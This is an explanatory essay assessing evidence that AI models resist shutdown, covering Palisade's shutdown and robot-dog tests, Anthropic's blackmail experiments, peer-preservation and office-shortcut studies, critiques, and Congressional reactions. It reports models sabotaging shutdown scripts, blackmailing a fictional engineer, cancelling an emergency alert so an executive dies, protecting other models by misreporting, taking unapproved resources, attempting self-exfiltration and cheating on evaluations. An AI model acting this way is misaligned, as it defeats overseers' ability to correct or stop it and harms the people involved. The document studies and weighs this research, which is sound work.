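One of the DeepMind authors distinguished a narrow kind of instrumental convergence from a general kind. In the narrow kind, a model keeps going because shutdown would stop the particular task it was given. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought the test showed only the narrow kind, which people can override by giving different instructions. Some commenters found the narrow kind frightening enough, since many feared scenarios also begin with somebody giving a system a task.

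A commenter suggested replacing the maths problems with a goal the model had acquired in training. Nobody could then remove the conflict by rewriting the prompt. One of the authors expected resistance to be stronger in such a test. The test would also better address the concerns of Omohundro and Bostrom, who wrote about systems with goals that persist from one session to the next.

### A robot dog and some loose ends

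In its later tests, Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more often when told "you will never run again", according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn*. The unfinished task can't easily explain this, because shutdown interrupts the maths either way. The result may point to some preference for continued existence. The ominous sentence may also make the situation look more like a story about a machine fighting for its life, which the model then continues.

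Rajamanoharan and Nanda's threat to wipe the model had no such effect, but they had already told it that shutdown took priority, and a clear instruction could easily hide a weak preference for avoiding shutdown. They accept that neither set of results rules out such a preference, and argue that too many other factors affect this test for it to measure one.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a later experiment in which a language model used a robot dog's camera to steer it on patrol. If a person pressed a big red button, the robot would shut down at its next action. In 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials, the model saw someone press the button and prevented the shutdown. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this rarer but did not eliminate it in simulation.

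With only ten trials, the true rate for the physical robot could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so it may be no lower than in simulation. The test is also weak evidence about motive, but it does show that the behaviour isn't limited to maths quizzes. A film of a robot dog ignoring its off button will also impress many people who wouldn't read the statistics.

Palisade admits that nobody has a robust explanation for why models sometimes resist. It is unclear why Grok 4 kept resisting under an instruction that almost completely stopped o3 and GPT-5 from doing so, or why that instruction seems to have been less effective in the system prompt. The Palisade researcher who wrote about the dispute sees the lack of an explanation as a weakness of the whole field. Experimenters can show that a behaviour exists, but they can't yet say what causes it or when it will happen again.

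The same researcher thinks people are right to ask how hard a team searched before it found something alarming. If an ordinary model has a 1% chance of misbehaving badly in any given set-up, a team that tries 300 set-ups has about a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once, while a team that tries two has about a 2% chance. The researcher says Palisade got its result on about the second thing it tried. If so, the result is much stronger evidence than it would be after a long search, though outsiders have to take Palisade's word for it.

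### Thorstad's four reasons

Thorstad accepts that Palisade's study supports the existence claim, and to some extent the prediction claim. He gives four reasons why it shouldn't make anyone much more confident in the catastrophe claim.

His best reason is that nobody could be harmed in the test, so the result is almost no guide to what the same model would do if its work were about to kill people who were begging it to stop.

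He also objects that this was one study of one task, and that philosophers of science warn against drawing broad conclusions from a single study. This was a fair criticism of the paper, but it has become weaker because the robot had a different task and other teams have since found related behaviour in quite different settings.

Thorstad's third reason is that most of the trouble came from Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually risky. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is true when the instructions tell models to comply. Without that instruction, however, three of the thirteen resisted almost every time, and they were the three most capable. This pattern fits the expectation that resistance will become more common as models improve, though three models are far too few to establish a trend.

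Finally, Thorstad points to Rajamanoharan and Nanda's success with clearer instructions. He reads their warning that a better model would replace the current one as a reason for the shutdown, but they meant it as a provocation. The models complied anyway, which is reassuring under either reading. Thorstad concludes that developers should state shutdown requests clearly and explain them, especially when a catastrophe is possible. That's sensible advice, but in a real emergency the person giving the order may be in a hurry and may not have written the agent's earlier instructions.

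### What newer tests found

Later researchers tried to remove the features that made Palisade's result hard to interpret. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks that a remote office worker might get. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a model had to finish and submit analyses before its virtual machine shut down, and it could either ask for more time or interfere with the shutdown. In others, the shortcut was to take another team's budget or use an account with more privileges.

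The researchers ran every task in eight versions, three times for each model, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took a shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Several of the tasks had nothing to do with shutdown, and the rules in two of the versions allowed the shortcut, so this figure isn't a rate of shutdown resistance. It is still far below the roughly 90% in Palisade's first condition.

The differences between the versions are more informative than the average. When the researchers blocked the official route, so that a model could succeed only by breaking the rules, models took shortcuts in 37 of 210 runs, compared with 4 of 210 when the route was open. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in under 1% if it didn't. Telling them the task was critical made no difference. This roughly fits the instrumental explanation, because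 the models broke rules mainly when it helped them finish.

Two models responded differently when a team needed 500 more credits to keep its cloud service running properly and had no approved way to get them. GLM-5.1, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, took the credits from another team without approval and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

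Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none in 168 runs each, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that resistance simply increases with capability. Developers' training choices presumably matter a great deal. In a follow-up that blocked the official route, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. Reminding them of the rules worked equally well.

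Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found few signs that the models knew they were being tested, with reviewers identifying 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs. But a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. The tasks were also short, with no live users or lasting consequences. The researchers warn against treating their percentages as estimates of risk in real use.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California, complicates the instrumental explanation. It reported that models will protect each other from shutdown. Kahn (2026) describes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* how the researchers put a model to work at a fictional company, assessing a second model or looking after its files. If the first model did its job honestly, the second would be shut down. Nobody asked the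 first model to prevent this, and it learned about the second only from documents it came across.

All eight models in the study sometimes misreported another model's performance or prevented its shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the documents described good relations between the two models. The behaviour was weaker, but still present, towards models that had been uncooperative. Unlike the others, Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused to do the work, called the shutdown unethical, and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

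A wish to finish the task can't explain this, because protecting the other model meant doing the task badly. Song said her team doesn't know the cause. Possible causes include role-play, imitation of human behaviour in the training data, and safety training that taught models to avoid harm so broadly that they avoid harming software too. Fortune (2026) quotes the team's suggestion of "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". If that is right, the behaviour grew out of the aversion to harm that developers wanted models to have.

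The study therefore strengthens the claim that models sometimes resist shutdown, but weakens the case that instrumental convergence explains all such behavior. Information about another model affected even self-preservation. Gemini 3 Pro prevented its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it had this information, but in only 1% when it didn't. A goal of completing the task would not, by itself, obviously explain this difference.

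Kahn also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind traced many earlier findings of this kind to prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Without such language, which they found businesses almost never use, scheming and sabotage fell nearly to zero. Song answered that her team's prompts contained no such language. Both results may be right, since DeepMind's concerns models protecting themselves and Song's mainly concerns models protecting others.

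Reports on current models are similarly mixed. According to Chin, Anthropic says that its recent Claude models score at or near zero on its well-known blackmail test, but its researchers also found other misconduct, including secret tampering with code. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every leading model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations. A good score on a famous test is weak evidence by itself, because developers can train against the behaviour it measures.

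### A demonstration with no surprise in it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, believes that AI could cause human extinction, but he doubts that demonstrations will persuade many of the people who disagree. A sceptic who understands the technology can say that the system's behaviour was unsurprising, given how the experimenters set it up and trained it, and that nothing bad happened because they took care to prevent it. The sceptic therefore sees no new reason to worry.

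A common reaction to Palisade's test is that a model told to finish some maths problems finished them. By Bayes' rule, people who would have expected this result whether or not AI was going to be dangerous have no reason to change their opinion.

Byrnes adds that people are bad judges of what they would have expected. Once they have seen what an algorithm did, it tends to look inevitable, even if they would have guessed wrong. The resistance stopped surprising Rajamanoharan and Nanda after they had studied it, but hindsight can't account for what they did next, which was to use their explanation to correctly predict that clearer instructions would end the resistance. A sceptic who finds all this obvious could similarly write down a forecast for the next test before anyone runs it.

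Some readers replied that the demonstrations so far have been feeble. One imagined a time traveller explaining guns to people who understand the chemistry and the drawings but laugh at the little piece of metal until the traveller shoots an apple out of somebody's hand. Byrnes agreed that a better demonstration would persuade some people, but not those who believe that nobody would be stupid enough to run a dangerous system, or that a manager or government would step in. He thought only an event that killed people could refute those beliefs. LeCun held a similar position in 2019, and no laboratory result has changed it.

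Another reader divided sceptics by what they doubt. Some think a truly intelligent machine would work out that it should be kind, some think such machines are centuries away, and some think people will keep control of them whatever they are like. Tests of misbehaviour can trouble only those who expect kindness, and even they may say today's models aren't clever enough to count. Nobody can safely stage a takeover to persuade those who trust in human control. This helps explain why the sceptical forecasters cared more about whether AI could evade deactivation in the wild than about published examples of self-preservation.

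One sceptic accepted Byrnes's caricature as a fair account of his own view. He thinks a system trained only to predict text will almost certainly not become a single-minded pursuer of some goal, so seeing that happen would change his view. But he said that seeing an AI pursue a goal people had given it, however many times, would not make him more worried. Palisade's test therefore could not meet his standard, since the experimenters supplied the goal. The California study comes somewhat closer, because its models acted on a goal that nobody had given them. It still falls well short of what he described, because the models' training went far beyond text prediction and they showed no sign of single-mindedness.

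Another objection was that demanding demonstrations is healthy, because if people could gain influence by warning of dangers without evidence, many would invent them. Byrnes replied that arguments can be sound without a demonstration, and that people ought to check them directly. The objector pointed out that most people can't check a complicated argument in someone else's field, so they must rely on something simpler, such as a demonstration, even when it proves less than the argument would.

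Byrnes advises experimenters to concede the point when a sceptic could have predicted the result. They can say that the demonstration was meant for people who couldn't, and then ask what the sceptic believes about human beings and institutions. That seems to me to be where the argument usually gets stuck, and it matches what happened in 2019 and 2023.

### Whom the tests moved

No well-known sceptic appears to have said publicly that Palisade's tests changed their mind. Palisade Research says that it has drawn attention from Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and that Elon Musk called the shutdown results "concerning". All three had been warning about AI for years, so their interest isn't evidence that the tests persuaded anyone.

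In the clearest recorded change of opinion, one of the DeepMind authors became less persuaded, writing that he "no longer" thought the case study added much evidence of general self-preservation. He had not changed his view of the danger, and he still thought it plausible that models have a slight tendency toward self-preservation and wanted people to study it harder.

The tests may have mattered more to people who needed only the existence claim. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of who should have the power to halt AI systems, law professor Perez (2026) cites Palisade's paper among the experiments showing that an AI can act against attempts to stop it. He then argues for emergency powers and several independent ways of stopping a system. His proposals don't depend on the models' motives or on whether any of them would let people die, so a lawmaker can accept them while giving the catastrophe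 claim a very low probability.

Palisade also made its paper's title more specific. In September 2025 the paper was titled *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. The January 2026 revision, which Perez cites, is titled *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. The new title gives a cause and limits the claim to some models.

Some of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 said they would take an interest once they saw such problems in existing systems. Now that these problems can be seen, asking those researchers again would be an easy way to find out whether they were really waiting for examples.

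### How the press explained it

The story spread quickly. By 30 May 2025, Small Wars Journal's *Advanced OpenAI Model Caught Sabotaging Code Intended to Shut It Down* (2025) had relayed a Futurism article to its military readers. Later that year, TRT World, drawing on the Guardian, began its report by saying that models may be developing a "survival drive". Further down, it quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, giving the instrumental explanation. Readers who stopped at the first paragraph would have seen only the survival-drive explanation, which Palisade's own researcher rejects.

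RealClearMarkets' *AI's HAL 9000 Problem, and What It Portends For the Future* (2026) compared the models to the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Its columnist correctly explained that such a system is trying to finish its job, not to live. He compared it to a robot that looks both ways before crossing the road because being hit by a truck would keep it from delivering the coffee. He was still very alarmed, and knowing that a machine has no will to live doesn't settle how dangerous it is.

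The psychologist Peter J. Marshall gave a calmer explanation in The Conversation, which Dnes.bg summarised in Bulgarian. Nobody panics when a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger, because its designers built it to do that. A rabbit running from a fox looks more like a model avoiding shutdown, but the rabbit has its life at stake and a model has nothing comparable. The rabbit's body works constantly to stay alive, even renewing its gut lining every few days from the food it absorbs. Marshall also wrote that resistance disappeared under clear instructions in one experiment but not in a larger one, and that nobody knows why some remained.

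Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argued that tales of AI with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. That is a reasonable answer to headlines about a survival drive, but like Zador and LeCun's 2019 article, it does not address Omohundro's argument. Such headlines may therefore have made it harder for readers to accept or reject Omohundro's argument, because they were debating a different claim.

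## Anthropic's blackmail experiment and its use before lawmakers

In May 2025, the month Palisade released its first shutdown results, Anthropic reported that its newest model had tried to prevent its replacement by threatening to expose a fictional engineer's affair. Within five weeks, a member of Congress asked about the case at a hearing.

### The test in the system card

Anthropic described the experiment in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The researchers told the model it was an assistant at a company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer carrying out the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

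Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but it still attempted blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values.

The model blackmailed less often when its successor shared its values, which fits the explanation that it resisted replacement only to protect those values. But that explanation would not predict a rate as high as 84%. The model may not have believed what the emails said about its successor, or it may have given some weight to its own continued existence. It may also have been playing the part that the story seemed to call for.

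Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. To elicit blackmail, Anthropic's researchers designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

Anthropic described extreme acts of this kind as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model, though more common than in earlier ones. This is consistent with the 84% rate, which is a share of the runs in one carefully built scenario, not of all the situations the model encounters. If only one situation in a thousand resembled that scenario, and the model behaved well in all the others, it would blackmail someone in less than 0.1% of situations. People who find the experiment alarming tend to quote the 84% figure, while people who don't can point to the much lower overall rate.

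The model also made little effort to hide what it was doing. Anthropic's reviewers spent dozens of hours on dozens of variants and saw only blatant attempts at self-preservation. They reasoned that if the model were also making subtle attempts, some would have been clumsy enough to notice. The argument is sensible for a model of that ability, but it will weaken as models get better at hiding things.

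Another result in the system card got less attention. Claude Opus 4 very rarely tried to escape from Anthropic's servers, but when researchers told it that it had already copied itself out, it generally continued the escape. Anthropic thought the model was being too obedient, since it was following notes supposedly left by an earlier copy of itself. The same act can therefore look like a wish to survive or like too much obedience, depending on who wrote the instructions.

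### Sixteen models and an executive called Kyle

In the June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch, then a doctoral student, and researchers at Anthropic extended the test to 16 models from several developers. VentureBeat reports that the models could read a company's emails and act on their own. They learned that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and that the company would wipe them at 5 p.m. that day. One Claude model told Johnson that his wife and the board would hear about the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

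The first rates below come from VentureBeat. The Gemini 2.5 Pro rate and the last three rates are less certain. They come from *Anthropic's Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
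| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (adapted scenario) | 12% |
| o3 (adapted scenario) | 9% |
| o4-mini (adapted scenario) | 1% |

The Decoder adds that the researchers had tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's own models, so a lower rate in another model may mean only that the scenario suited it less well. The figure for o3 is still interesting because, in Palisade's test, the model almost always prevented its shutdown when nobody had told it to comply. If both results reflected one general drive to survive, o3 would probably have resorted to blackmail more often.

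Lynch and colleagues also tried to test a threat to the model separately from a conflict over its goals. When they told models that a newer system with the same objectives would replace them, many still resorted to blackmail. Some of these models wrote that self-preservation was critical, and others that they distrusted the replacement. In another scenario, where the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal but nobody threatened to replace the model, all 16 models leaked confidential documents to an outsider at least some of the time. With neither a threat nor a conflict, the models mostly behaved safely.

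So either factor was enough to produce harmful behaviour. The leaks are evidence that models will break rules for a goal, but they aren't shutdown resistance. The results from the threat alone are closer to the question of shutdown, but they have the same ambiguity as the 84% in the system card, because a model that distrusts its replacement still has an instrumental reason to stay.

One scenario bears on Thorstad's best objection to the Palisade tests, that nobody could have been hurt in them. In it, an executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in a server room, and the AI could cancel the emergency alert that would bring help. Most models cancelled it. News Ghana reports an average cancellation rate of about 60% across models and 94% for DeepSeek-R1. Lynch and colleagues made the scenario extreme on purpose, to find out whether there was anything the models would refuse to do.

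This weakens Thorstad's objection somewhat, because models let a person die to avoid being replaced, though only in a simulation. It gives little support to the catastrophe claim, because a goal such as protecting American interests, which one model cited when it let the executive die, might outweigh one man's life, but human extinction could not serve that goal.

Telling the models not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37%. In the DeepMind version of Palisade's test, clear instructions that shutdown came first had ended resistance entirely. The instructions in the blackmail study only ruled out some ways of preventing shutdown.

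### Did the models think it was real?

The researchers also had Claude consider whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it concluded that it was in a test.

This seems to count against the idea that the model was knowingly acting out a story, since a model that believed the scenario was fictional would have more freedom to misbehave. It also suggests that tests may understate how much models would misbehave in real use. Both conclusions are tentative because the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random. A model that was already going to refuse may have been more likely to point out how implausible the emails were. And a model continuing a thriller in character might write that the situation is real because the character would think so.

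However often the model reached each conclusion, its overall blackmail rate can't have been higher than 55.1%, well below the 96% in the ordinary version. If the scenarios were otherwise alike, asking the model to think about its situation made it less likely to blackmail anyone.

Lynch told VentureBeat that permission barriers mostly prevent today's systems from threatening the companies that use them. The researchers had not seen the behaviour in real use. Benjamin Wright, a co-author at Anthropic, said that they had deliberately left out safeguards such as a person or a second program checking the model's output. But he also called the models' violation of direct instructions a failure of training, a criticism that applies even if the scenario is far-fetched.

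### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), the best-known criticism of this kind of research, compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the paper in July 2025.

Those attempts seemed to go well at first. Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised almost as a child, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to do the same with another chimp, Nim Chimpsky, and recorded every exchange. When he reviewed the tapes, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. The chimp's longest "sentence", at 16 signs, was just a string of requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published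 his results.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want it to have. They argue that researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, often omit proper comparison conditions, haven't settled what would count as scheming, and describe models as if they had human intentions. They also worry that most of the papers come from a small community that already expects dangerous AI and may therefore see it too readily. They say they want better experiments because the danger could be serious.

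Critics object to the blackmail test mainly because Anthropic built a path to the unethical act and blocked the alternatives. In its supplementary material, Anthropic acknowledged that the story put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. The test therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but not how often they would do so in less contrived circumstances. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly, since the performance doesn't reveal what the actor wants or what he will do after the play.

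Some of their general criticisms fit the blackmail study less well. They ask researchers to show that a behaviour is repeatable, because a tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out might have made an honest mistake, while a pattern of bad calls would suggest cheating. In the blackmail study, the behaviour was repeatable: models from several companies blackmailed the executive in at least 79% of runs. Lynch and colleagues also had a comparison condition, in which they removed both the threat and the conflict. It shows that the models were responding to those features, but it can't rule out role-play, because a model that imitates fiction would also have no reason to blackmail anyone in a story without a threat to the AI.

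It is harder to know how often models misbehave in situations that nobody designed to provoke them. The rate of about 5% in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tasks suggests that Summerfield and colleagues were right not to treat 96% as a guide to ordinary use. Even so, 5% would be substantial for a system that handles thousands of tasks a day.

Summerfield and colleagues also anticipated several objections. They agreed that a model capable of scheming poses some risk even if it has no tendency to scheme, but considered it much less worrying if it does what people tell it. They also rejected the argument that the stakes are high enough for researchers to accept weak evidence. They replied that letting the stakes affect how one reads the evidence leads to groupthink, and that unreliable work will damage the whole field's credibility. They seem right about how to read the evidence, but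 a government can still act on weak evidence when the possible harm is large.

Anthropic had already conceded much of the factual criticism. According to FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, Anthropic said that models aren't generally eager to cause harm but were willing to do so "when we closed off ethical options". The company and its critics mainly disagree about how much a result obtained this way should worry anyone.

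### What Anthropic learned a year later

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to find the cause. The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training. For the Claude 4 models, this training had consisted almost entirely of conversations with a user and had hardly covered situations in which a model acts through tools such as email. In those situations, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text. The researchers think it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems in science fiction often do.

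They had some evidence for this. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, perhaps because the character it learned in safety training then had less influence on its behaviour. They also trained a model on invented stories about AI systems that behave well, which reduced misbehaviour even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In one experiment, a large set of such stories, together with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

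This is good support for those who said that the models were imitating fiction, and it comes from the company that ran the experiment. But it is less comforting than it may sound, because an agent that imitates films can still send a threatening email. The Next Web (2026) commented that playing an evil AI is not very different from being one.

The imitation account and the instrumental account may also both be true. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model's reasoning that its main goal was to serve American interests, and that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability". This is almost exactly Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. The model may have worked it out from the situation, or learned from its training text that fictional machines reason like this. Its written reasoning can't show which, and Summerfield and colleagues warn that such reasoning reflects only part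 of what determines a model's output.

Anthropic's first attempts to reduce this misbehaviour through training were disappointing. The researchers wrote thousands of scenarios much like the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which an AI resisted temptation. Average misbehaviour on three tests, including the blackmail test, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI had resisted, it fell to about 3%. The researchers got a similar improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice.

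The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. But Kutasov and colleagues say that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. The zero for Opus 4.5 is therefore much better evidence of a real improvement. Even so, Kutasov and colleagues say that their checks can't rule out situations in which the model would choose to do something catastrophic.

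A famous test also gets harder to use because later models may have been trained on descriptions of it. Anthropic saw a similar effect in 2025, when an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from one of the company's published experiments, probably because transcripts of it were in the training data. A newer model might recognise Kyle Johnson from the blackmail test and behave well for that reason.

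This history is encouraging for LeCun and others who trust engineers to fix such faults, since Anthropic found a bad behaviour and largely removed it within a year. It fits the prediction claim equally well. That claim allows for substantial efforts at prevention, and Anthropic made such an effort only after its ordinary training had failed.

### What members of Congress made of it

On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why the United States must lead in AI. Chairman John Moolenaar opened by calling leadership in AI a defining question for the century, according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, was a witness.

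Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about the experiment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, an account of the hearing, quotes Dunn as saying that Claude had "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer" in a test scenario. He also asked about research on "sleeper agents", models that could behave normally for months before doing something harmful.

Dunn correctly said that the model had attempted blackmail and made clear that this happened in a test. Calling the engineer "the chief engineer" is a trivial mistake, although it could suggest someone who really works at Anthropic. But the question, at least as Mowshowitz reports it, omits the important fact that the researchers had left the model only one alternative to blackmail. Someone who didn't know that could easily overestimate how readily Claude resorts to blackmail.

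At the same hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". The blackmail test supports Dunn's concern that a current model can act against the people who run it (the existence claim), but it offers little support for Krishnamoorthi's warning, which is much closer to the catastrophe claim.

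Peter Wildeford, an analyst whose summary Mowshowitz quotes, called the hearing the most serious discussion of human-level AI that Congress had ever held. He was judging its tone, which doesn't show that the experiment changed anyone's mind. Nobody recorded what the members believed beforehand. Dunn may already have been worried, or an aide may have given him the question. His interest still shows that someone in his office thought the story was worth several minutes of a hearing meant to be about China.

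David Sacks, the investor Donald Trump had chosen to advise him on AI, dismissed the experiment. In Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get the model to do what they wanted.

If that number is right, it matters, but less than Sacks suggests. That much searching would justify ignoring a single odd transcript. It can't explain why the model then blackmailed people in 96% of runs of the same scenario, or why models from other companies did so about 80% of the time, even though nobody had tailored the scenario to them. A long search mainly suggests that such situations are hard to find, as Anthropic had said in its system card. Sacks had a good argument against anyone who expects blackmail in ordinary use, but not against the claim that there are situations in which models resort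 to it.

By the summer of 2026, lawmakers were asking about real incidents. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that 29 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, wrote to both companies in August after their agents had broken out of security tests and hacked other firms. The letter to Anthropic, released by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, requested the exact task prompts, the scoring incentives and the models' written reasoning, including any about "avoiding detection or shutdown". Summerfield and colleagues wanted almost the same details from researchers, because such details help show whether a model was following instructions or doing something nobody had asked for.

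A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar quotes Anthropic's answer about one of these models, Mythos 5. The model had correctly worked out that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Claude behaved much better in the blackmail study when it thought it was in a test, whereas Mythos 5 seems to have gone ahead because it thought it was in a simulation. This kind of belief can evidently make a model's behavior better or worse, so developers can't rely on it for good behavior.

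Lawmakers had started writing rules about stopping AI by 2024, too early for the blackmail experiment to have influenced them. Perez notes that the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a "stop" button or something similar for high-risk systems. The same year, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it. When members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, they had both experiments and incidents to draw on, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Legislators can also support an off switch as an ordinary safety measure, like the one on an escalator, without having a view on whether AI systems will resist being shut down.

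### Why this story may have travelled further

The blackmail story seems to have spread more widely than Palisade's count of failed shutdowns, though nobody appears to have measured this. Dunn asked about it in Congress, Sacks rebutted it, and Thorstad remembers it as the detail in the system card that "caused a stir". But these are only a few examples, and the Palisade result also got international coverage.

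One possible reason is the timing. Anthropic released the result along with a major new model, when journalists were already writing about the launch. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported the blackmail alongside Anthropic's decision to give the model a higher risk rating than any before it. People may also have trusted the result more because Anthropic seemed to have nothing to gain by it, although critics could reply that making a product sound frightening also makes it sound powerful.

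The story is also easy to retell, because people already know what blackmail is. To understand why it matters that o3 altered a shutdown script, a listener has to know what a script is and why the model had been told to solve maths problems. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, contains a threat, a victim and a motive, and a reader can repeat it without having read the article. This explanation is plausible but remains conjecture.

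Summerfield and colleagues describe an earlier case that fits the same pattern. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and had pretended to be blind. The story appeared in the *New York Times*. People who retold it often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for the model. But Summerfield and colleagues chose this example because it had spread, and stories that had victims but were never repeated would be hard to find.

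A randomised comparison could test the idea fairly cheaply. A researcher could give one group of legislative staff the blackmail story, another Palisade's figures, and a third a version of the story in which the model only emails pleas to its managers. A month later, the researcher could ask all three groups what they remembered and what they thought of the existence, prediction and catastrophe claims. It would be especially useful to know whether those who remembered the affair also remembered that the model had only two options. Anyone who had forgotten that would be poorly prepared if an opponent like Sacks brought it up to make the whole experiment sound like a trick.

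## Written arguments tested on the general public

Few members of the public will spend 80 hours discussing AI risk, as the median sceptical forecaster did. If they come across the argument, it will probably be in a few paragraphs. Several groups have tested how persuasive a few paragraphs can be, but they mostly asked people about extinction or regulation and rarely about shutdown.

### Ten arguments and a decoy

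In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote up ten arguments that AI threatens humanity and tested them on about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the procedure. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or substantially disempower it. They then read one argument, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. Some people read a decoy instead. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

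The estimates were high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave 3%, though for extinction alone. People who seek out the subject give even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 50% among a Harvard audience before the talk began.

In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimate after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate for the ten real arguments rose by about 1.3%, presumably meaning percentage points. If 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence even for the basic finding that reading an argument for AI risk makes people somewhat more worried about it.

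Grace and Young also ranked the arguments by how much they raised people's estimates. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives the wording of the arguments.

| Kind of argument | The claims, in brief | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human processes getting out of hand | People with far more power may choose what others would call a catastrophe; AI may speed up and spread other dangerous technologies; events may move too fast for people to choose | Largest increases |
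| New agents | AI systems may gain power and pursue goals at odds with human welfare; a more able "species" may dominate humans; people may hand their decisions to more competent systems | In between |
| Assorted, with the decoy | Nobody understands the systems' inner workings; AI may intensify harmful competition; big changes bring big risks; AI may help make music | Near the bottom |
| Expert opinion | The median expert in several groups puts the risk somewhere between 0.4% and 5% | Last |

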